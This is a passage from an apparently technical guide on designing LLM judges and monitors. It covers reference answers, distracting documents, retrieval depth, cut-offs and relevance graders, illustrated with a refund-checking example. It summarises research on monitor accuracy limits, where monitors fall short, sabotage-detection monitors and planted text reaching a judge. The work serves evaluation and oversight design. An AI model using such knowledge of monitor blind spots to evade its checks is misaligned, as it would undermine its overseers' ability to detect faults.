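The false-alarm counts are high partly because the researchers ran the judge three times and counted a complaint if it appeared in any run. The 12.4 comes from 100 error-free answers and the 20.9 from a set of 50, so the size of the increase is approximate.

The wrong document also raised the share of errors found, although the researchers had predicted no change. They think the judge flagged more of the text, and some of the extra flags happened to identify real errors. Adding irrelevant documents to the right source did much less harm than replacing it.

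### When a reference answer helps

Many builders already have a correct answer for each test question and might give it to the judge in place of the source, or alongside it. On FRANK, where the reference is a correct summary written by a person, this went badly:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
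| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| The reference | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| The article and the reference | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong. Showing the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference then lowered it by 0.160, removing 82% of the gain.

The result was the opposite on HaluEval QA, a set of questions with one correct answer each. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 when the supporting facts were added, and 0.919 when the reference answer replaced those facts. Part of this advantage arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, which makes it easy to pass. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the facts (85%).

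The difference comes from how many outputs are acceptable. If a question has one right answer, anything that conflicts with the reference is wrong, but an article has many acceptable summaries. Suppose an article about a factory fire covers the cause and the injuries. The reference summary mentions only the injuries, while the summary under review mentions the cause. A judge that relies on the reference will flag the statement about the cause, even though it is true, because nothing in the reference supports it.

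This doesn't explain why the judge relied on the reference when it also had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one, but they didn't test this.

The refund case has both kinds of reference. Whether the customer is owed a refund has one right answer, so telling the judge that answer would help, although a shop usually knows it only for test cases. A sample reply is one of many acceptable replies, so a judge that sees it might object to a correct refusal for offering an exchange that the sample doesn't mention.

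The FRANK result comes from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one set of summaries, though two repeat runs of the conditions with a reference gave almost the same scores. The HaluEval result was an exploratory addition, also run three times.

The FRANK and RAGTruth figures also depend on a matcher, a small language model that decides whether a judge's complaint points to an error that annotators marked. The matcher is lenient. On FRANK, it accepted 96% of the matches it checked for the judge without the article, while a second model accepted 75%. With the article, the figures were 91% and 72%, so the leniency is about the same in both conditions. On RAGTruth, the source's apparent benefit disappears under a rule that only compares quoted text, with 95% of errors found without the source and 92% with it, though this rule gives credit for quoting the right passage even if the complaint misses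 the error. The LLM-AggreFact and HaluEval scores are firmer evidence because they don't depend on the matcher.

Before running the experiments, the researchers also wrote down 83 predictions with pass marks, and 32 passed. Most of the quantitative predictions drawn from their theory failed, but those about the reference summary held. They stored the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so nobody else can verify when they wrote them.

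### The judge's own beliefs

Some judges don't follow the reference even on questions with a single correct answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark answers against the reference provided. With the original references, most judges were right more than 90% of the time. With randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points across four question sets, often because it rejected answers that matched the reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points. The losses almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's existing beliefs, so the judges could do the comparison, but their own beliefs overrode it.

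A judge can also create its own reference by answering the question first and then grading the other answer against its own. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that this helped judges spot wrong answers when their own answer was correct, but judges that were confident in a wrong answer marked down correct ones.

Showing a judge the question, even without supporting facts, may be enough to make it flag more correct answers. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the judge had no supporting facts and flagged 54% of correct HaluEval answers when it saw the question with the answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not explain the whole difference.

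The risk is greatest where the shop's policy is unusual. If most shops allow 30 days, a judge may apply 30 even with the 14-day clause in its prompt. The test set should include cases where the policy contradicts the answer the judge gives without it.

### A record with gaps

Material can also be authentic and relevant but incomplete, like the amendment record from which Shah and colleagues removed half the replacements. The table covers only the 24 bad answers whose replacement was missing from the record. The judges could still work out from the two documents that one had replaced the other:

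| Judge | Caught with no record | Caught with the incomplete record | Caught when warned that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Changing the record's wording from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't restore the lost catches. The warning restored most of them for three judges, although the improvement for Claude wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It also brought back false alarms, and GPT-5.5 raised as many as it had without any record. The warning therefore seems to have made judges rely on the texts again instead of weighing them against the record.

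When the record was complete, the judges did about as well as a simple lookup in it. The shop could therefore have a program look up the current clause, and focus on keeping the register of clauses complete.

### An upper limit on accuracy

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a classical result from statistics to show how much the input limits a monitor. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of what the monitor sees in good cases, and $P_1$ the distribution in bad ones. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs:

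$$\text{TV} = \max_A \left[P_0(A) - P_1(A)\right]$$

It is 0 if good and bad cases look exactly alike and 1 if they never look alike. Now let $A$ be the set of inputs that a particular monitor passes. It passes a share $P_0(A)$ of good cases and flags a share $1 - P_1(A)$ of bad ones, so:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P_0(A) - P_1(A)\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TV}$$

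A monitor reaches the limit if it passes exactly those inputs that are more likely in good cases than in bad ones. The refund judge might face any of these situations:

| What the judge sees | TV | Highest balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the replies, which read the same for proper and wrongful refunds | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the replies, but half of the wrongful ones mention a 30-day limit and no proper one does | 0.5 | 0.75 |
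| The reply, the country, the dates and the current clause | 1 | 1 |

In the second situation, the best judge flags every reply that mentions 30 days. It catches half of the wrongful refunds with no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is $(0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75$. A stronger model couldn't do better, because the other wrongful refunds look like proper ones.

Adding text never lowers this limit on how well a judge can perform, because the judge could always ignore the addition. The harm from irrelevant passages must therefore come from how the judge uses its input. Leaving out the source, however, can lower the limit.

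Builders can rarely calculate TV for real cases, because they don't know the two distributions. A measured score gives only a minimum for TV. Opus's score of 0.587 without documents implies a TV of at least $2 \times 0.587 - 1 = 0.17$, before allowing for sampling error, but the true value could be much higher.

### Why judges fall short of the limit

Xu built a test in which TV is known. An AI service has several customers, and a monitor must decide whether a response has leaked another customer's data. Some leaked values are of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. The rest are as plausible as the customer's own values, so the monitor can't tell from the response that there was a leak. TV equals the share of leaks in which the value is of the wrong type.

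When TV was 0, nine models scored about 50%, which is the best possible. When TV was 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu then added a short rule telling the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. This raised the average for the seven models tested with and without the rule from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of their gap to 100%. The rule made no difference when TV was 0, as the bound implies.

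Xu divides a monitor's total shortfall into three parts. In the formula, $\text{TV}_H$ is the largest difference that a monitor could exploit using only the knowledge it has:

$$1 - \text{balanced accuracy} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TV} - \text{TV}_H)}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV}_H) - \text{balanced accuracy}}_{\text{utilisation}}$$

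Each part needs a different remedy. If the refund judge doesn't see the purchase date, the builder has to supply it. If the judge doesn't know that the order's code, "C7", means a non-refundable item, the builder has to explain the code. If the judge has everything it needs but never counts the days, the builder has to tell it to.

A second experiment separated information from procedure. In these cases, the response alone revealed nothing. Some monitors also received a second run of the same request with different data for the other customer, because a value that changes between runs must depend on that data. Others received the customer's true value. The table shows balanced accuracy with and without a rule to compare the values:

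| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The response alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The response and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The response and the true value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

Neither the evidence nor the rule was enough alone. In the top right cell, the monitor had to predict the value from the second run, and its prediction matched the real value only 1.2% of the time.

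Other judges also made errors when they could see the relevant material. In another condition, Mohammadi's judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply. It flagged runs with hidden faults at a rate 69 percentage points higher than matching correct runs, compared with 100 points higher when it had to check each step. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave judges the correct guidelines for customer-service conversations, but GPT-5 caught only 78% to 84% of violations. The researchers had selected violations that another judge had missed, so ordinary ones may be easier to catch.

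Xu's title says that the shortfall "is not capability", but the evidence for this is limited. The study tested only nine models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship with capability, and the 16-point shortfall that remained after the rule was added is unexplained. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current ones, and most of the cases were synthetic. Since one short rule changed the scores so much, other wordings might change them too.

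Explicit rules can also do harm. In another of Xu's tests, where monitors looked for models that agree with whatever the user believes, a comparison rule lowered GPT-4o's score from 99% to 89%. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge a general list of error types raised its catch rate on an instruction-following test by 8 points but its false-alarm rate by 19. A check should therefore be specific to the task, and the builder should measure its false alarms.

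### Listing the evidence for each error

These results suggest a procedure for deciding what to put in the prompt:

1. List the errors that the judge has to catch.
2. For each error, name the evidence that would reveal it.
3. Supply that evidence, with an instruction that says what to compare.
4. Leave out material that only resembles the evidence.

For the refund judge, the first three steps might produce this table:

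| Error | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Refund granted too late, or refused in time | Customer's country, purchase and request dates, and that country's current clause | Count the days and compare them with the limit |
| Decision based on an outdated clause | The date on which the current clause took effect | Confirm that the purchase came on or after that date |
| Refund issued without an eligibility check | Log of the assistant's actions | Find the check before the payment |
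| Wrong amount refunded | Order and payment records | Compare the two amounts |
| Promise that the shop doesn't allow | List of permitted promises | Look up each promise in the reply |

The fourth step removes the Canadian clause, the car-park memo, the handbook line about January sales and any model reply. It also removes the previous Irish clause, because the customer bought the headphones after the current clause took effect. The judge can catch a reply based on either wrong clause without seeing that clause, because the right clause contradicts the reply.

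A program could check dates, amounts and the order of actions, leaving the judge to read the promises. The row on promises needs the most testing, because Mohammadi's step-by-step judge caught one of four invented promises every time but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases.

The builder can check the evidence column before calling any model. For each error, a program builds the judge's input for a case with the error and for a matching case without it, then compares the two inputs. If a refund on day 20 and a refund on day 10 produce identical inputs, the dates are missing and no judge can tell the cases apart. The inputs must also differ in something the check uses, so a difference in order numbers wouldn't help.

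A judge told to check for specific errors can miss others. When Xu told monitors to compare only the requested field between two runs, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When told to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean responses. Because of these false alarms, a broad instruction to look for anything wrong is a poor way to catch unlisted errors. Instead, someone at the shop can regularly check a sample of replies that the judge passed against the full order record and add any new kind of error to the table.

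## Setting how many passages to retrieve

Even when we know which clause the judge needs, a search may rank others above it. Suppose the search in the refund case ranks the Canadian clause first, the previous Irish clause second and the current Irish clause third. At a retrieval depth (k) of 1, the judge gets only a wrong rule, while at k = 3 it gets the right rule and two wrong ones. Each additional passage may bring the missing evidence or another distraction.

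### The rise and fall of accuracy

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, tested four models on Natural Questions and varied the number of retrieved passages, up to each model's limit. They compared BM25 with e5, a stronger neural retriever. The top 40 passages from e5 included one with the answer for 90% of questions, compared with 73% for BM25.

As more passages were retrieved with e5, every model's accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply or levelled off. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell only slightly. Accuracy therefore peaked at fewer passages with e5, the better retriever, and fell more after the peak.

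One reason is that e5 usually finds the answer near the top, so later passages seldom add evidence. Another is that a strong retriever's wrong passages are more distracting. To test the second reason alone, Jin and colleagues gave three models one correct passage and a growing number of wrong ones. Accuracy generally fell as wrong passages were added, and e5's did more harm than BM25's or random ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro coped well with random passages but not with hard negatives. Missing evidence can't explain these losses, because the correct passage was always in the prompt.

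Two studies found similar curves. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), accuracy peaked at one or two documents with the paper's own retriever and at about three with ColBERT, another neural retriever. With BM25, the weakest of the three retrievers, accuracy was still improving at five. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports the best results with three passages in one specialist field and five in another. These numbers don't transfer directly to other systems, because a "passage" can be anything from a few sentences to a whole document.

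### A simple model of the trade-off

A small model with invented numbers shows how the best depth depends on the search and the judge. Let $R(k)$ be the chance that the evidence is among the first $k$ passages. Let $d$ be the harm from each extra passage, measured as the share of the judge's advantage over guessing that it removes. A judge without the evidence guesses, and a judge with the evidence and nothing else is right 95% of the time:

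$$\text{accuracy} = 0.5 + 0.45 \times R(k) \times (1-d)^{k-1}$$

| k | R(k) | Accuracy, d = 0.005 | Accuracy, d = 0.02 | Accuracy, d = 0.05 | Accuracy, d = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.812 | 0.803 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.844 | 0.824 | 0.786 | 0.730 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.744 | 0.650 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.868 | 0.776 | 0.653 | 0.555 |

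With d = 0.02, the best of these depths is 5, but 10 is almost as good. With d = 0.05, the best depths are 3 and 5, and 10 is about 4 points worse. With d = 0.10, the best is 3.

Adding $m$ passages to the first $k$ raises accuracy only if the harm per passage is below a break-even value:

$$d < 1 - \left(\frac{R(k)}{R(k+m)}\right)^{1/m}$$

For the search in the table, going from 1 passage to 3 is worthwhile if d is below 0.155. Going from 3 to 5 is worthwhile if d is below 0.053, from 5 to 10 if d is below 0.019, and from 10 to 20 if d is below 0.0045. The threshold falls quickly because later passages seldom contain the evidence.

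The formula also shows why a better retriever should peak earlier. Suppose it finds the evidence with probability 0.75, 0.86 and 0.89 at depths 1, 3 and 5. Going from 3 to 5 then helps only if d is below 0.017. With d = 0.02, the best depth falls from 5 with the old retriever to 3 with the new one, even if the new one's wrong passages are no more misleading.

The best depth rises when a verdict needs several passages. If the judge needs both the refund clause and a list of excluded items, and the search finds each independently, the chance of having both is $R(k)^2$. With d = 0.02, accuracy is then 0.753 at k = 5, 0.777 at k = 10 and 0.748 at k = 20, so the best depth doubles from 5 to 10.

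### Newer models and questions that need several facts

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested three models that are about a year old on 50 questions about a collection of 609 news articles. Each question needed between two and four facts from different articles. The passages were 256 tokens long, so 200 of them came to about 50,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the search found every fact, and the percentage that each model answered correctly:

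| k | All facts found | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 58 | 24 | 38 |
| 10 | 28 | 60 | 36 | 44 |
| 25 | 44 | 70 | 38 | 50 |
| 50 | 58 | 72 | 56 | 58 |
| 100 | 64 | 74 | 58 | 58 |
| 200 | 90 | 78 | 68 | 70 |

With 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but gains of 20 to 44 points between k = 4 and k = 200 are too large to dismiss. None of the models shows the later fall that Jin and colleagues found. Each extra passage may harm newer models less. The questions also needed several facts, which favours retrieving more passages whatever the model. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't test older models or single-fact questions on the same collection.

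Missing evidence was the main problem. On the full set of 2,255 questions, the top ten passages included at least one needed fact 82% of the time but every needed fact only 19% of the time. The researchers also gave the models every article needed to answer the question plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total. GPT-5 then scored 82%, Sonnet 68% and Gemini 80%, at least as high as with 200 retrieved passages.

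The result reversed when the models also had to cite every line that supported the answer. The share of questions answered correctly with complete citations was highest at k = 4 for all three models. Between k = 4 and k = 200, it fell from 34% to 22% for GPT-5, from 26% to 12% for Sonnet and from 26% to 20% for Gemini.

The fall matters for a judge that has to name the clause it used, but the scoring probably exaggerates it. GPT-5 scored 34% at k = 4, although the search had found all the facts for only 14% of questions. When the search missed a fact, there was no line to cite for it, so retrieving fewer passages left fewer citations to get right.

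### Where the simple model fails

She et al. varied the number of retrieved passages from 1 to 10 and found that most of the flips in guardrails' verdicts already appeared with one passage. The model, by contrast, assumes that the first passage does no harm and that every extra passage does the same amount. When GPT-oss-20B judged responses, its flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. If each passage had the same independent chance of flipping the verdict, eight passages would have flipped 65% of verdicts. For the other guardrails that judged responses, the flip rate rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points.

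The later passages still did harm, because they changed the direction of the flips. On harmful queries, going from one passage to ten raised the share of flips that were negative from 55.1% to 94.7% for Llama Guard 4 and from 50.4% to 75.1% for Llama Guard 3. In the earlier formula for the net loss of catches, $f(2n-1)$, Llama Guard 4's factor $2n-1$ rises from 0.10 to 0.89, so the loss would grow almost ninefold even if the flip rate stayed the same.

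One fix is to multiply the judge's advantage by $1-e$ whenever the prompt contains any retrieved text, where $e$ is a penalty applied once, however many passages are retrieved. This penalty doesn't change which nonzero depth is best, but it can make retrieving nothing the best choice, for instance for a guardrail that needs no documents.

For judges that check an answer against its source, even d = 0.02 may be too pessimistic. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, the judge found 92% of marked errors when given the source alone. Hiding the source among two, five or ten irrelevant documents lowered that share by only 2 to 5 percentage points. If ten documents caused a loss of 5 points, each made the judge miss about 0.6% of the errors it would otherwise have found. With d = 0.006, a depth of 10 would do better in the model than 5 or 20.

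That estimate is probably too low for a single run of the judge, because pooling three runs hides misses that occur in only one or two of them. A rival refund clause might also do more harm than an irrelevant document.

Kumar and colleagues also tested how much of the right source the judge needs. For each claim in an answer, they selected the three nearest sentences in the source, which together made up 11% of the text. With only these sentences, the judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, perhaps because some correct claims depended on sentences outside the selection. Giving the judge only the other 89% of the text nearly tripled the false alarms.

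Searching separately for each claim may matter as much as the number of passages retrieved. A single search on the customer's whole message has to rank passages about the refund period, the excluded items and the delivery charge together. Three narrow searches, each with a small k, could find all three clauses and return fewer irrelevant passages.

### Rules for where to stop

Suppose the refund search returns these passages, with invented similarity scores:

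| Rank | Passage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canadian refund clause | 0.84 |
| 2 | Previous Irish refund clause | 0.83 |
| 3 | Current Irish refund clause | 0.79 |
| 4 | Irish exchange clause | 0.61 |
| 5 | Car-park memo | 0.18 |

The simplest rule is to retrieve a fixed number of passages, k. This makes cost and length predictable, but it returns the same number of passages whether the evidence ranks first or tenth. In this example, k = 2 would miss the current clause.

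A similarity cut-off keeps every passage above a certain score, such as 0.70. Unlike a fixed k, it can return nothing. But the right passage may score 0.8 for one query and 0.5 for another. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, measured this on NeuCLIR, a collection for testing search systems. A cut-off of 0.50 kept 76% of the relevant snippets on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between queries. Raising it to 0.60 reduced the average to 43%. A fixed k also lost relevant snippets. Retrieving 30 snippets per query kept 76% of the relevant ones, and retrieving 25 kept 68%.

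Adaptive k sets a different depth for each query. The method, from *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA* (2025), cuts the ranked list of passages at the largest gap in similarity scores, then keeps a few more passages as a buffer. It needs no training and only one search. In the refund example, the largest gap is between the exchange clause and the memo, so the rule keeps four passages before adding the buffer.

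Other methods use more than the gap. *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems* (2026) groups past queries by difficulty, then gives a new query the depth that suited its group. In a live comparison, this raised F1 by 36.64%, and on easy groups it used up to 14% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) trains a model to choose a lower and an upper limit on similarity, so it can drop the highest-ranked passages, which a normal cut-off never does, as well as the lowest. This might remove the Canadian clause, but in another case it could remove the evidence.

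A stopping rule works down the ranking and decides after each passage whether to continue. One version stops when the score drops sharply. If the limit is a drop of 10% of the top score, the search stops before the exchange clause, where the score falls from 0.79 to 0.61. *PACE-Mem* (2026) also considers how many passages the system has already selected, and favours passages that add something new. That could discard a second copy of the same clause, but it would keep rival clauses because they contain different information.

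Another version stops retrieving when the model reports that it has enough evidence. This is risky if a distracting passage comes first, because the refund judge might stop at the Canadian clause and never reach the Irish one.

| Rule | Refund passages kept | What the rule guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed k = 2 | Ranks 1–2 | The number of passages |
| Cut-off at 0.70 | Ranks 1–3 | A minimum similarity |
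| Adaptive k, before the buffer | Ranks 1–4 | Nothing about the evidence |
| Stop at a sharp drop | Ranks 1–3 | Nothing about the evidence |
| Conformal cut-off, if calibration gives 0.55 | Ranks 1–4 | An average chance of keeping the evidence |

The wrong clauses score higher than the right one, so any of these rules that keeps the right clause also keeps the wrong ones. Changing the threshold can't separate them, but a filter on country and date could.

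### Calibrating a cut-off

Conformal calibration chooses the cut-off from past cases in which someone has identified the right passage. The builder first sets the share of relevant passages that the cut-off may lose, $\alpha$. With $n$ past cases, the procedure sorts the right passages from most to least similar to their queries. The cut-off is the similarity of the passage at this position:

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

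Suppose the shop has 19 past cases and accepts losing the right clause in 10% of new cases. The position is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the cut-off is the 18th-highest similarity among the 19, which is the second-lowest. If a new case comes from the same mix, the similarity of its right clause is equally likely to take any of the 20 places among the old and new scores. Only the two lowest places fall below the cut-off, so the clause is kept with a probability of at least 90%.

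On NeuCLIR, Chakraborty and colleagues found that this method met its targets. At a target of 95%, it removed 22% of the text, and the F1 of the final answers rose from 0.69 to 0.72. When they replaced the similarity score with GPT-4o's rating of each snippet's relevance, it removed 47% of the text and F1 was 0.71. A Llama model decided which snippets counted as relevant, so the guarantee covers what that model considers relevant. The researchers checked a tenth of the snippets by hand.

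Once calibrated, the rule is an ordinary similarity cut-off, which makes one of the paper's comparisons puzzling. The uncalibrated cut-off of 0.50 and the calibrated one both removed 35% of the text, but the first kept 76% of the relevant snippets while the second met its 90% target. Two cut-offs on the same score that remove the same amount of text should keep almost the same snippets. The paper may have used different scores or averaged them differently, so the comparison isn't good evidence that calibration selects better passages. The benefit of calibration is that the builder knows roughly what share of the evidence the cut-off loses.

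The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. The shop could meet a 90% target with 98% for common Irish refunds and 60% for rare Canadian ones, so it should check each group separately.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used calibration for fact-checking. Their method makes one set of passages that may support a claim and another that may refute it, so a judge using it can see both sides of a case. If suitable evidence is among the candidates, each set includes at least one valid passage with probability $1-\alpha$. When both kinds of evidence exist, both sets do so with probability at least $1-2\alpha$.

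The researchers tested the method on VitaminC, which pairs claims with different revisions of the same Wikipedia text. With a 90% target, the support set included valid evidence for 92.1% of claims and the refutation set for 92.9%. The support set averaged 3.26 passages. An ordinary cut-off reached about the same coverage with 3.07 passages, but only when the researchers chose it using the test answers. To include every supporting passage instead of at least one, the calibrated set needed 8.31 passages.

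Coverage fell when the cases varied more or came from a different dataset than the calibration cases. On FEVER, another fact-checking set, support coverage was 83.3% against the 90% target, even with calibration cases from FEVER. A cut-off calibrated on FEVER gave only 77.9% coverage on VitaminC. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that a related method, which filters the claims in an answer, is also fragile when cases differ from the calibration data or when distractors are present. The shop should recalibrate when it adds a country or changes its retriever.

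Verdicts can be inaccurate even when coverage is high. When Jenkins and Cardei replaced their scoring model with a weaker one, the support set grew to 6.71 passages, which kept support coverage on VitaminC near the target, at 87.7%. But verdict accuracy fell from 89.8% to 51.6%.

Calibration also can't recover evidence that the search never found. In a small trial with a real search, the top eight passages contained no support for 176 of 194 claims. Most of these claims were remarks by the answering model about missing information, so the trial doesn't represent ordinary fact-checking. Still, the system should have abstained on the 142 claims with no evidence for or against them, but it abstained on none of them.

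### Long records

A monitor's builder has to decide how much of a record to show it, and testing only on short records may lead to the wrong choice. Xu tested seven monitors on recorded sessions of 2 to 64 turns, with a second run for comparison. Five monitors stayed level or improved as the sessions grew, by up to 9 percentage points. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, were nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance. The short-session scores didn't predict which monitors would fail. The average over all seven declined smoothly, a pattern that no individual monitor followed.

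*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that longer review windows increased both catches and false alarms for all six judges tested. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026 conference paper) found that monitors often did better with less information in its sabotage tests.

### Choosing a depth for the refund judge

The builder can measure the two parts of the trade-off separately. To estimate $R(k)$, the shop takes past cases where the right clause is known and counts how often the search returns it among the top 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 passages. This needs no calls to the judge. If the clause is missing from the top 20 in many cases, better search terms or a lookup by country will help more than retrieving more passages.

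To estimate $d$, the builder puts the right clause in every prompt and adds the wrong passages that the search returns. Suppose the judge's balanced accuracy is 0.95 with the clause alone and 0.90 with four wrong passages added. Its advantage over guessing has fallen from 0.45 to 0.40, so:

$$d = 1 - \left(\frac{0.40}{0.45}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.03$$

For the search in the worked model, this value is below the break-even value for going from 3 to 5 passages (0.053) and above the break-even value for going from 5 to 10 (0.019), so a depth of 5 seems best under the model. Since guardrails didn't follow the model, the builder should confirm this depth by running the complete system at several depths on bad cases and their clean twins.

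Neighbouring depths may be impossible to tell apart. In the worked model with d = 0.02, the results at depths 5 and 10 differ by only 0.001, which no test of practical size could detect. The smaller depth is then the better choice, because it costs less to run and gives planted text fewer chances to reach the judge.

The builder should also retest other settings after changing the number of passages retrieved. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a model's internal state to determine how to handle retrieved documents. A classifier trained on prompts with five documents lost more accuracy on longer prompts than classifiers trained on prompts of those lengths. A confidence threshold that works for the refund judge at k = 5 may likewise be wrong at k = 10.

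## Filtering, arranging and training against irrelevant text

Changing the number of passages can't remove a wrong clause that ranks above the right one. The builder can try to filter out that clause, present the passages differently, change the judge's instructions, or train the judge to handle irrelevant text. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from models that answer questions, so the gains may not carry over to a judge.

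### Grading passages before the judge sees them

A relevance grader is a model that scores each retrieved passage so that software can discard the poor ones. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built one from T5-large, a language model with 0.77 billion parameters. Their grader scored about ten passages per question, one at a time, and the system compared the scores with two thresholds:

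- If at least one passage scored above the upper threshold, the system split the passages into pieces of a few sentences, graded each piece, and kept the relevant ones.
- If every passage scored below the lower threshold, it discarded them all and searched the web instead.
- Otherwise, it used both the trimmed passages and the web results.

The third option makes the system less dependent on the grader. In early trials without it, the grader's mistakes easily spoiled the results. The full system improved answers on four question sets, including a set of true-or-false questions about public health. Related designs have the model write notes on each document's relevance before answering, or compress the documents into short summaries.

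The web search is a poor fit for the refund judge because it would mostly find other shops' refund terms. If no passage qualifies, the judge should report insufficient evidence.

### Why a grader can share the judge's blind spot

Like a reranker, a grader scores how well a passage matches a question. Amiraz and colleagues found that reranking raises the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages near the top. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with other retrievers. For more than 60% of questions, neural retrievers returned at least one passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 in the top ten results.

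The labels used to train a grader can add to the problem. Yan and colleagues took their positive examples from the Wikipedia page about each question's subject, and acknowledge that not all of these passages were relevant. A grader trained this way may learn to recognise passages about the right subject, whether or not they help answer the question. Their negative examples were better because they came from search results that resembled the question.

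In the refund case, the customer's message mentions headphones and a refund, and the Canadian clause matches it well. The grader can reject that clause only if its input also includes the customer's country.

The benefit of a grader depends on whether its mistakes overlap with the judge's. Let $M$ mean that a wrong passage would mislead the judge, and $G$ that the grader keeps it. The share of wrong passages that still do harm is:

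$$P(M \text{ and } G) = P(M) \times P(G \mid M)$$

Suppose 20% of wrong passages would mislead the judge, and the grader keeps 20% of wrong passages. If the grader's mistakes are independent of the judge's, only 4% of wrong passages get through and mislead the judge. If the grader keeps exactly the passages that would mislead the judge, the figure is still 20%, and removing the other 80% has not helped.

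The builder should therefore test the grader on the passages that distract the judge most. Using a different model as the grader may help, but probably not much, because models tend to rank passages similarly by how misleading they are. A filter on country and date avoids the problem because it ignores the wording, but it works only if every clause has the correct labels.

### What a grader loses when it drops the right passage

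An earlier example had a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.95 when it saw only the right clause, and 0.90 when it also saw four wrong passages. Suppose a grader removes every wrong passage but also drops the right clause in a share $r$ of cases, which leaves the judge guessing. Balanced accuracy is then:

$$0.95(1-r) + 0.5r = 0.95 - 0.45r$$

This is above 0.90 only if $r$ is below 11%. If the grader removes only half of the harm, $r$ must be below about 6%. A grader that is right 90% of the time could therefore make this judge worse.

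Kumar and colleagues in effect tested a very bad filter when they removed the most relevant 11% of each source. This mostly led the judge to flag correct statements because it could no longer find support for them, and false alarms nearly tripled. The share of marked errors it found also fell, from 92.7% to 87.0%, a smaller drop than the researchers had predicted.

A filter can also remove a lot of text without improving the verdicts. When the same judge checked summaries of long documents, giving it only the best-matching parts changed its balanced accuracy from 0.692 to 0.680, which is within the margin of error.

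### Does the order of the passages matter?

Language models often use text near the beginning or end of a prompt better than text in the middle, so a simple remedy might be to put the best passages at the ends. Cuconasu and colleagues tested this.

When Qwen-2.5-7B was given one relevant passage and four weakly distracting ones, its accuracy was 82.7% with the relevant passage last, next to the question, and 79.0% with it second. But distracting passages also had more influence near the beginning or end of the prompt. In a prompt of ten passages, a highly distracting one had a distracting effect of 36–44% there and 28–34% in the middle.

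One question was when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The relevant passage, which mentioned the 2002 Winter Games, came second. The model answered 1996 when a passage about the country's Summer Games came fifth, but 2002 when the researchers moved that passage to third.

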